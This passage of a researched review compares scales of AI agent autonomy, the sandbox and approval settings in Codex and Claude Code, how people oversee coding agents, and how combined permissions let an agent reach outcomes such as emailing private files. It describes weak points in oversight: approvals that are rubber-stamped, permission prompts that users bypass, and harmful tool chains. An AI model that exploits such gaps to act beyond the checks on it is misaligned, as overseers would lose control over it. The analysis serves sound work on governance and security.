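| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice and preferences; the user can pause it and request changes |
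| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or needs a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its log or shut it off |

The tools are the same in every row, so they can't distinguish the levels. Feng and colleagues instead count tools as part of "agency", the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In one of their examples, an agent that can only use a calculator runs all day in the background without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy. By this definition, a new tool changes an agent's autonomy level only if the user's role changes too.

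Under their proposed test, however, adding a tool could raise an agent's level even when the definition leaves it unchanged. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user, and rates it Level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, the user gets more involved in each further round, first by approving and rejecting, then by giving advice, until the agent passes. Without an email tool, the caterer's agent would fail to deliver a reminder until somebody sent the message for it. With the tool, it could pass in the first round and move from Level 2 to Level 5.

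Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Adding a tool could invalidate an agent's certificate, because the tool may create new occasions for the agent to consult the user, as one that can alter a database does. The developer would then have to apply again, though the agent might well receive the same level.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organization's own agents by risk, adopts these five levels and cites J3016 as an example of levels that support regulation. Other scales use similar names with different meanings. At Feng and colleagues' Level 3, the user is the consultant. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes a scale with a level called "AI as a consultant", at which the AI plays a substantial part but only when a person calls on it.

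### Scales that count tasks or actions

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of an AI agent, along with efficacy (how much the agent can perceive and affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. An agent's ratings on all four make up its profile.

One scale for AI agent autonomy, running from A.0 to A.5, adapts SAE International's levels of driving automation. At A.1, the agent can do a single automated task, and the person it works for directly oversees everything else. At A.2, it can do a range of tasks, and that person must be ready to take control. At A.3, it handles most tasks but needs a person's input for critical decisions.

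The step from A.1 to A.2 thus depends partly on counting tasks, so a tool that gives a one-task agent a second task could move it up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize SAE's Level 1 as a single automated system and Level 2 as combined automated functions. This is looser than J3016, under which two features that both control speed remain at Level 1. Tasks are also harder to count than kinds of motion control. For example, an email tool lets the caterer's agent write to late customers as well as list them. Writing to them could count as a second task or as part of the single task of following up on unpaid invoices.

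A new tool is more likely to raise an agent's efficacy than its autonomy. An agent that can only observe has an efficacy rating of E.0 in any environment, and the rating rises as its actions become more numerous or have larger effects. For agents that can act, the rating also depends on whether the environment is simulated, physical or "mediated" (the agent affects the real world only through people). Some software actions fit none of these categories well. For example, an agent that deletes a company's live database does real damage without going through a person or moving a physical object.

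Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 without tools at A.2 for autonomy and E.2 for efficacy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 and E.3. The two systems run on different models, so the comparison can't show how much of either difference comes from the tools. AlphaGo, a program that only plays the board game Go, is also at A.3, although its efficacy is E.1. When Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss how profiles change, they connect tool use with efficiency, and better reasoning with autonomy.

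Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, include tools in autonomy itself. They score agents by reading the code that runs them, which avoids the cost and risk of trying them out. Their scheme has two groups of attributes, each scored lower, middle or higher:

- **Impact:** the actions the agent can take, and the environment it runs in.
- **Oversight:** how the developer has organized the agent's interactions, how it involves a person, and how easily people can see what it is doing.

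An agent that can only converse gets the lowest score for actions, one with preconfigured tools gets the middle score, and one that can run code gets the highest, because code can do almost anything a computer can. The caterer's agent reached the middle score with its first file tool, so adding email would not change its score. Letting it run code would give it the highest score, even if she had to approve every command.

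Cihon and colleagues tried the scheme on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and found that an application's levels often differed from one attribute to another. For example, GPT-Academic can run code in an unconstrained environment but always consults the user, while AutoTx never consults the user but has only preconfigured tools. The scheme has no total score, so it doesn't rank one above the other.

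The three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. For actions, the attribute that a new tool affects most directly, kappa was only 0.30, the lowest of the five attributes. Developers can add their own tools or other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do.

Stein, one of the authors, has since taken a different view. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) attributes an agent's autonomy to how people configure it and not to its tools, which determine its "action space", the set of actions it can take. On this view, as on Feng and colleagues', a tool can let an agent do more without making it more autonomous.

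The closest government work sorts tools and controls instead of ranking agents. Stein's study uses a taxonomy from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that divides tools into those for perception, reasoning and action. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports that the framework advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and, listed separately, its access to tools and data. The framework also recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's work.

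The table compares what happens on each measure when an agent gains one more tool and its approval rules stay the same.

| Measure | Effect of the new tool |
| --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues: autonomy level | None by definition, but possibly a higher level in their test |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.1 to A.2 if it adds a second task; otherwise usually none |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy | Higher if the agent can affect more than before |
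| Cihon and colleagues: actions | Higher for a first tool or for code execution; otherwise none |
| Cihon and colleagues: human involvement | None |
| Stein: autonomy | None |
| Stein: action space | Larger |

Whether adding a tool makes an agent more autonomous therefore depends first on which scale is used. Anyone who claims that it does should specify whether they mean that the agent can now do more or that a person now does or decides less.

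### Access settings and approval settings

Makers of coding agents have built a similar distinction into their products. *Agent approvals & security*, from OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes two layers of control. The *sandbox mode* limits what Codex is technically able to do, such as where it can write files and whether its commands can reach the network. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces these limits. The *approval policy* determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval.

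Users can combine the two in many ways:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | Never ask | Reads files, changes nothing and asks nothing |
| Read-only | Ask on request | Reads files, and asks before editing, running commands or using the network |
| Write in the workspace | Ask on request | Edits and runs commands in the project folder, and asks before editing outside it or using the network |
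| Write in the workspace | Ask about untrusted commands | Reads and edits files, and asks before running commands outside a trusted set |
| Full access | Never ask | Acts without a sandbox or approvals |

The first and last rows have the same approval policy, but an agent in the first can't change any files. Cihon and colleagues' scheme would give both the highest score for human involvement but very different scores for impact. OpenAI uses "autonomy" in a way that includes access, noting that users who turn off approval prompts can still control Codex's "level of autonomy" by choosing a sandbox mode.

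A third setting determines who reviews Codex's approval requests. According to OpenAI, the user does so by default, but eligible requests can go to a reviewer agent instead. Using the reviewer agent doesn't change the sandbox, and the agent sees only actions that already need approval.

Although the settings are separate, changing one can alter the effect of another. Under the "ask on request" policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. If a developer keeps that policy but turns on network access for commands, Codex can run commands that it previously had to ask about. However, Codex always needs approval for an external tool's action if the tool's description marks that action as destructive.

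Anthropic makes a similar division in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the mode determines whether Claude asks before it acts, and the sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most file edits, shell commands and network use. Another mode lets it edit files in the working folder without asking, and "bypass permissions" turns off nearly all prompts. Rules that deny an action apply in every mode, so a user can turn off these prompts and still block particular tools.

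On March 24, 2026, Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, an option that has a classifier review Claude Code's actions. Before that, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans, and current versions of Claude Code start in it for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

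The new default changed who reviews an action but didn't change the agent's tools. Under the working definition, this raises autonomy because more actions happen without a person deciding. That is true even if the classifier is stricter than the person it replaces, so higher autonomy doesn't always mean weaker checking.

Software can also check an agent's work afterward. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an AI agent the company uses for security triage. When monitoring software reports that Codex did something unusual, the triage agent examines the original request, the tools Codex used and the approvals it received. OpenAI could add or remove this step without changing what Codex can access or when it must ask for approval.

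### How people oversee coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People who dislike delegating may stop using Claude Code long before their 750th session, which could explain some of the increase.

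More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. New users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

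The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

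Claude also limited its autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. An approval setting therefore doesn't fully determine how often an agent consults its user.

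Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified 73% of them as involving a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always agree. Anthropic reports an acceptance rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may pay more attention to a plan than to one of many shell commands in a day, or the commands may be less objectionable.

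A 97% approval rate could be reasonable if nearly all the requests were safe. To see whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

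The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support its change of default. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain if the testers were reading carefully. A user who accepts prompts without reading them is still an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, just as a distracted driver is still the driver under J3016.

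Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Some rules users created were broader than they looked, such as one allowing any Python command, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. Auto mode ignores such rules because they would let commands skip the classifier.

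### Which tools people give agents

Stein studied what agents can access by examining 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used a language model to sort them into tools for perception (such as searching a database), reasoning (such as using a calculator), and action (such as editing a file or sending an email).

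Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over those 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. They made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so the trend may be weak evidence about agents in a catering business.

Stein estimated use from download counts, which were available for about a quarter of the tools. An agent may call a downloaded tool thousands of times or never, so the counts are better evidence of what developers were trying out than of what agents did in everyday work. They also don't show whether an agent had to ask before using a tool. Stein cites a survey of companies and developers in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. An agent with a powerful tool may therefore still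 have little freedom to use it.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of adding tools on autonomy. Stein tracked tools but didn't measure how much people supervised the agents that had them. Anthropic measured supervision in Claude Code, but it didn't vary the tools, and the models, users and tasks all changed over the same months. In its study of other companies' agents, Anthropic could examine only single actions, not how they combined into longer sequences. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models, a better product and more practiced users could each have contributed to these changes.

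*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test because it compares the same models operating a computer through its screen, with and without MCP tools. For most models, the tools improved accuracy and reduced the number of steps. But the benchmark measures how well an agent completes a task, not how much a person has to do or decide. An agent that completes a task correctly in fewer steps may still need just as many approvals.

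A direct experiment would keep the model, tasks, approval rules and checker the same, and count the steps that a person carried out or decided. To test whether two tools together have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, it would need the four conditions that Young and Stanton used for ACC and automated steering: neither, each one alone, and both.

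## Why a set of permissions can allow more than each one does

Even without such an experiment, it is possible to work out on paper what an agent can do with a particular set of permissions.

### An office assistant with four permissions

Suppose an office manager gives instructions to an AI assistant through a chat window. She can grant it up to four standing permissions: to read email, read files, write files and send email. The assistant doesn't need her approval for anything a permission covers. With only one of them, it can do the following:

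| Only permission | What the assistant can do |
| --- | --- |
| Read email | Find a message and tell her what it says |
| Read files | Find last quarter's sales figures and tell her |
| Write files | Save text based on what she typed |
| Send email | Send a message based on what she typed |

If she had four assistants with one permission each and wanted to send a client a sales report, she would have to copy the figures herself from the assistant that found them to the one that saves the report, and then give the text to the one that sends email. Combining permissions removes some or all of these steps.

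| Permissions held together | What becomes possible |
| --- | --- |
| Read email, read files | Check a customer's message against the price list and tell her the answer |
| Read email, write files | Save a list of the orders in the inbox |
| Read email, send email | Answer or forward messages |
| Read files, write files | Turn figures from several files into a report |
| Read files, send email | Email the contents of a file to anyone |
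| Write files, send email | Keep a copy of what it sends |
| Read email, read files, write files | Write the report a colleague's email asks for and leave it in a folder |
| Read email, read files, send email | Look up what a customer asks about and reply |
| Read email, write files, send email | Answer messages and keep a log |
| Read files, write files, send email | Find figures, write a report, save it and send it |
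| All four | Do the same when the request arrives by email |

With permission to read files, write files and send email, the assistant can do the whole job after a single request. No one has to pass results from one step to the next, so it has more autonomy under the working definition than any of the single-permission assistants.

This can go wrong without an attacker or a faulty tool. If the sales folder also contains staff salaries and the assistant thinks they belong in the report, it sends them to the client. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, discuss a similar assistant, which prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a named recipient. They point out that access to a document does not necessarily include authority to send it. The manager may have meant to let her assistant read the salaries and send email,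 but not email the salaries. Software that checks only whether the assistant may use each tool would still let it do so.

### Union and reachability

In a car, the union of the engaged features' functions is enough to determine the automation level. For the assistant, the union of its permissions is a list of four kinds of action, the same four that the separate assistants could take. The list doesn't include the client having the sales figures, because that outcome results from two actions in order, with the second using what the first produced.

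To find such results, start with the permissions and add whatever they make possible. Then add whatever that makes possible, and continue until nothing new appears. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes this procedure with rules of the form *S* → *T*, meaning that an agent with everything in *S* can obtain everything in *T*. If *A* is the starting set, then *C*₀ = *A*, and each round gives:

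*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ ∪ (the *T* of every rule whose *S* is contained in *C*ᵢ)

The final set is the closure of *A*, written cl(*A*), and it contains everything reachable from *A*. Two rules are enough for the sales figures:

1. {read files} → {assistant has the figures}
2. {assistant has the figures, send email} → {client has the figures}

| Starting permissions | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
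| Read files | Assistant has the figures | Nothing |
| Send email | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both | Assistant has the figures | Client has the figures |

The closure of the pair contains a result that neither separate closure contains. In general, cl(*A* ∪ *B*) contains everything in cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*) and sometimes more. Chains can also be much longer than this one. In Spera's example, an agent that books a trip to Paris starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile. Applying eight rules over five rounds adds ten more capabilities. The last is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote.

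Spera uses closure to prove that safety is "non-compositional", meaning that two sets of capabilities that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together. The smallest example has two capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, a forbidden result *f*, and the rule {*u*₁, *u*₂} → {*f*}. The rule must have at least two conditions because, if every rule had only one, each result would trace back to a single permission, and checking permissions one at a time would be enough.

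Starting from nothing, adding *u*₁ or *u*₂ alone makes one item reachable, but adding both makes three reachable, a surplus of one in the sense used earlier for drivers. This example contradicts Spera's claim elsewhere in the paper that the gains from adding capabilities always diminish, but the proof about safety does not depend on that claim. The underlying idea is not new. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how combined capabilities can give a user more power than intended.

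The closure will be too small if the rules are incomplete, for example if the person writing them forgets that the assistant can also share files through a web link. It may also include far more than the assistant ever does, because it describes what the assistant could do with its permissions.

### Permissions that were never active together

Suppose on Monday the assistant may read the payroll folder and write notes for itself, but may not send email. It saves a summary of the salaries in its notes. On Tuesday the manager withdraws its access to the payroll folder and lets it read its notes and send email. The assistant can now email the salaries to someone, although it never had access to payroll and email at the same time.

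A reviewer who checked each day's permissions separately would find no way for the salaries to leave the office on Monday and no access to payroll on Tuesday. To judge Tuesday correctly, the reviewer has to consider that day's permissions together with whatever is already in the notes. The same applies to memory some agents keep between sessions and to a folder that two agents share.

*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguishes the authority to read a file from access to the information in it. In one example, two users, Baker and Charlie, each have private files, and both can read and write a shared mailbox file. Charlie copies a private file into the mailbox, and Baker gets the information by reading the copy, without ever having the right to read the original. The copy may be incomplete, and it won't reflect later changes to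 the original.

Under another of their rules, a user who can read one thing and write to another can pass information from the first to the second. An assistant that reads files and sends email can do the same. The client who receives its report learns what is in the files without having permission to open them.

Withdrawing a permission therefore doesn't undo everything it allowed. Zhou and Zhang note that withdrawal can block future reads, but that information the agent has already stored needs separate controls, and nobody can recall what a recipient already has. Withdrawing an agent's credentials also doesn't necessarily stop a request it has already submitted to another service.

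Earlier actions also matter when a permission has a limit. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but together they buy two items, which is more than the user allowed. A single agent can make the same mistake if its first order times out and it tries again, because the first order may have gone through. In neither case does an output feed into a later step.

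### Counting the combinations

The office assistant's four permissions form six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four, or 11 combinations in all. A set of *n* permissions has 2ⁿ subsets. Leaving out the empty set and the *n* single permissions, the number of combinations is:

2ⁿ − *n* − 1

| Permissions | Pairs | All combinations of two or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
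| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

A reviewer who spent one minute on each combination of 20 permissions could check all the pairs in a little over three hours, but checking combinations of every size would take almost two years without a break. Each additional permission roughly doubles the total time.

Most combinations of tools are harmless, often because neither can use the other's output. A currency converter and a meeting-room booking tool can do little together that they can't do separately. Even in the office example, combining permission to write files with permission to send email adds only the ability to keep a copy of what the assistant sends.

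Many of the other combinations have the same problem. Suppose the manager wants to keep the contents of her files and inbox from leaving the office by email. Six of the 11 combinations would let them leave, and each of the six contains at least one of two pairs: read files with send email, or read email with send email. Spera calls such a pair a *minimal unsafe set*, meaning a set that allows a forbidden result but wouldn't if any one member were removed. Every larger set that contains the pair is unsafe for the same reason. If 20 permissions included only one such pair, 262,144 combinations would contain it, a quarter of the total.

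"Unsafe" here means only that the permissions together allow something the manager has chosen to forbid. If she set up the assistant to email reports to clients, she wants it to be able to both read files and send email.

Reviewing each permission separately would miss both pairs. A reviewer could correctly conclude that permission to read files does not let the assistant send anything out of the office, and that permission to send email does not let it see the files. Reviewing each permission more carefully would not help, because the assistant needs both to send the files out.

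Checking every pair of permissions can still miss a problem that takes three. Suppose the manager is happy for the assistant to email file contents when she asks, but doesn't want outsiders to get them just by writing in. To send an outsider file contents automatically, the assistant needs permission to read email, read files and send email. No two of these are enough, because it has to receive the request, look up the contents and reply.

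Testing one set is quick because the time Spera's closure procedure takes grows in proportion to the size of the rules. Listing every minimal unsafe set can be slow because there may be a great many. Spera also classes deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe as a hard problem, but this appears to be a mistake, because a reviewer can run the closure procedure once on the whole set and once with each member left out.

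### When no general test exists

In the 1970s, researchers studying shared computers faced the related question of who could end up with access to a file if users could pass rights to one another. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents the rights in a system as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a *subject*, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an *object*, such as a file. Subjects also have columns, since one subject can have rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object.

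Commands change the matrix. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects or objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it. In one of the paper's examples, Sam uses four commands to create two files and let Joe run one and read the other.

Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell of the access matrix that did not already have it. They call this a *leak*, though it need not be harmful. An owner who deliberately shares a file also leaks a right. To get a useful answer, they suggest first removing from the matrix anyone the owner trusts not to pass on the right.

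They proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every possible matrix and set of commands. The proof uses a *Turing machine*, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of states. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how a matrix can imitate any such machine:

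1. Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
3. Another right marks which cell the machine is reading and what state it is in.
4. Each command carries out one kind of move by replacing these rights. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no procedure can do.

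In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, whose main result still holds. One error was in a proof about a simpler class of systems, and the other was in a translation between two versions of the question.

Harrison and colleagues noted that, despite their theorem, it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe, or to find a procedure that works for a whole class of systems. For instance, if no command can create anything, the number of possible matrices is finite, so a procedure exists. They showed that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

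### When the answer is quick

In October 1976, two months after that paper appeared, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules may "interact in extremely complex ways". They nevertheless found a set of rules for which the question has a fast answer. In the *take-grant model*, subjects and objects are points in a diagram, and arrows between them represent rights. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing the diagram:

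- Take: a subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- Create: a subject can make a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights it holds.

If the diagram contains only subjects, *p* can obtain a right over *q* exactly when some subject already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects that subject to *p*. The arrows can point either way. Surprisingly, this means a subject who can only give rights to a colleague can also receive rights from that colleague.

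In Snyder's example, subject *a* can grant rights to *c*, and *c* has a right that *a* lacks. *a* creates a new object and gives *c* the right to grant rights to it. *c* then grants the right that *a* lacks to the new object, and *a* takes it from there. When the diagram also contains passive objects, the conditions are more complicated, but a computer can still check them in time proportional to the size of the diagram. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives an algorithm of this kind.

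The question is easy in the take-grant model because the model has four fixed rules, while Harrison and colleagues allowed any commands that fit their format. Subjects can create new things without limit in both models, so a ban on creation doesn't explain the difference. According to a computer security textbook chapter, *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Minsky and later Sandhu developed further models to find the boundary between systems with a decision procedure and those without one.

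### What the theorems mean for agents

The 1976 theorem concerns systems in which the rights themselves can change. The office assistant's permissions are fixed, so the theorem doesn't prevent the manager from working out what the assistant can reach. The closure procedure always gives an answer when the list of rules is finite.

The theorem is relevant when agents can create other agents, pass permissions to them, or change their own settings. No single test will then work for every arrangement, but a test may still exist for a particular product, especially if its delegation rules are as simple as take and grant.

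*SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in agents, goes further, arguing that predicting whether an agent will take a certain sensitive action, given any possible input, is equivalent to predicting whether a Turing machine will stop. It concludes that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. The equivalence is reasonable for an idealized agent with unlimited memory and time, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because predicting exactly what an agent will do is much harder than setting a limit on what it can do. If the office assistant has no way to send anything out of the office, it can't email a client, whatever it has read or planned. Such a limit may be overcautious, because it counts results that the agent would never produce, but the manager can rely on it without predicting the agent's behavior.

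The take-grant results show that limits of this kind can be quick to calculate, but the basic test assumes the worst case, in which every user cooperates in passing on the right. Snyder therefore also calculated how many users have to take part, a number he calls the conspiracy. Needing several people gives an office some protection, since one of them may refuse or ask what the file is for. An agent with all the necessary permissions does not need anyone else's cooperation, so giving one assistant the permissions that four employees used to hold separately can remove this protection, even if the office as a whole has no more access than before.

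The model also leaves out what a file contains and why someone wants it. The manager could use the model to learn that sales figures can reach a client, but not whether a particular report should be sent to one.

### Evidence from AI agents

Tasks that depend on several capabilities at once seem to be common. Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks for agents and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in the first benchmark and 36.5% in the second). For the first benchmark, Spera used an automated rule to identify the dependencies and checked it against human labels on a tenth of the sample. Tests on two further datasets were still pending. Spera works for a company that sells AI systems and has filed for a patent on the method, so he has an interest in the problem seeming widespread. The figure is also weak evidence of danger, since most joint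 dependencies are probably ordinary, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before offering a package.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, for three kinds of tool that could form a harmful chain. Many servers offered at least one kind, and 82 of those servers, or 22%, had 100 or more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. Only two servers offered all three kinds, so a reviewer who looked at one server at a time would almost never see a complete chain, although an agent connected to several servers might have one. The count covers the tools on offer, not which ones people connect to the same agent.

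Combinations can also cause accidents. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, then asks it to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so the agent publishes the key too. The user asked for both steps, and both tools worked correctly. Adam and colleagues observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku but don't report how often it happened.

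Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested a small agent with five tools, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in four risky scenarios. One scenario involved chaining tools, and the agent did something unsafe in all ten of its runs without safeguards. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these problems, so the result shows that chaining can cause harm but doesn't measure how often it does in ordinary work.

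In July 2026, Microsoft warned companies of a similar risk in its security guidance on agents. If a company connects an agent to its code repository, ticketing system, files and email, each connection may seem to carry little risk, but together they let the agent link information from all four and carry out a series of actions that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft gives no measurements, but it describes how an agent's permissions build up. A team gives the agent read-only access because that is quick and seems safe. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds write access, often more than the job needs, without reviewing the whole role. Microsoft advises companies to analyze an agent's permissions together, because roles that are each reasonable can combine to allow a chain of actions with serious effects.

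## Rules that judge permissions as a set

Microsoft advises analyzing an agent's permissions together, but that advice leaves open which combinations a reviewer should reject. Security researchers have written rules for which combinations to reject, first for employees, then for phone apps and now for agents.

### Separation of duty

If one clerk can both order goods and authorize payment for them, the clerk can pay for an order nobody needed. *Separation of duty* gives the two steps to different people, so a clerk may do either step but not both. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri write in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security in 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing that a lock that needs two keys is more robust, because no single accident or breach of trust can open it.

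In *role-based access control*, an administrator gives permissions to roles, such as cashier, and gives roles to people. Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard*, describe two forms of separation for such systems. Each specifies a set of roles and a number *n*, which is at least 2:

- **Static:** no user may hold *n* or more of the roles.
- **Dynamic:** a user may hold them all, but may not activate *n* or more of them in one session.

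A static rule might stop anyone from being both billing clerk and accounts receivable clerk, or from holding three of the four purchasing roles. As an example of a dynamic rule, Ferraiolo and colleagues describe an employee who is both cashier and cashier supervisor. The supervisor approves corrections to a cashier's open drawer, so the employee has to drop the cashier role, which closes the drawer, before acting as supervisor.

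Applied to cars, a static rule would forbid a carmaker from fitting both ACC and lane centering. A dynamic rule would allow both but stop the driver from turning them on together, so the car could never reach Level 2.

The dynamic rule has a serious gap when it is applied to people. Li and colleagues point out that a user can do half of a sensitive task in one role, end the session, and finish it in the other role. They conclude that the rule helps limit what a user can do at any one time but doesn't enforce separation of duty.

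The static rule has a similar gap when roles change. In one of their examples, Bob orders goods, then loses permission to order and gains permission to authorize payments. He can then authorize payment for his own order although he never held both permissions at once, just as the office assistant could email on Tuesday the salaries it saved on Monday. An older version of dynamic separation closes this gap by keeping a history of each order and letting each person perform any step, but only one per order.

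Rules about roles also fail if an administrator puts every permission for a task into a single role. Li and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of role rules enforces separation of duty is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But checking one user is easy, because the office manager only has to list her assistant's permissions and see whether they cover the whole sensitive task.

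Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, favor allowing only one role per session. When users can activate several roles together, their permissions add up in ways that are hard to notice, and a reviewer has to consider every combination of roles. With one role per session, an administrator who wants to combine permissions has to create a new role that contains them all. The office manager would have to define a role such as "report sender", and a reviewer could see in one place that it allows both reading files and sending email.

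Ferraiolo and colleagues limit "user" to human beings for simplicity, though they note the concept could include autonomous agents. The limit matters because the rule relies on the second person's judgment. If the manager splits the permissions between two assistants, and the second emails whatever the first leaves in a shared folder, she has followed the static rule without gaining an independent check.

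### Kirin and phone permissions

In 2009, an Android phone showed its owner the list of permissions an app wanted, and the owner could accept the whole list or not install the app. Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel (2009), in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification*, proposed a check called Kirin that compares the list with nine rules during installation. One rule bans a single permission that only software developers need. Most of the others ban combinations, such as these:

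| An app may not have all of these | What they could allow together |
| --- | --- |
| Detect calls, record audio, use the internet | Recording calls and sending them to someone |
| Find the phone's precise location, use the internet, start when the phone starts | Tracking the owner all day |
| Receive text messages, write text messages | Altering or hiding incoming messages |

In each of the first two rules, one permission lets the app keep running or detect when to act, another lets it collect private information, and a third lets it send that information out. Many ordinary apps need one or two of these permissions, so banning any one of them would reject far more software than banning the combination.

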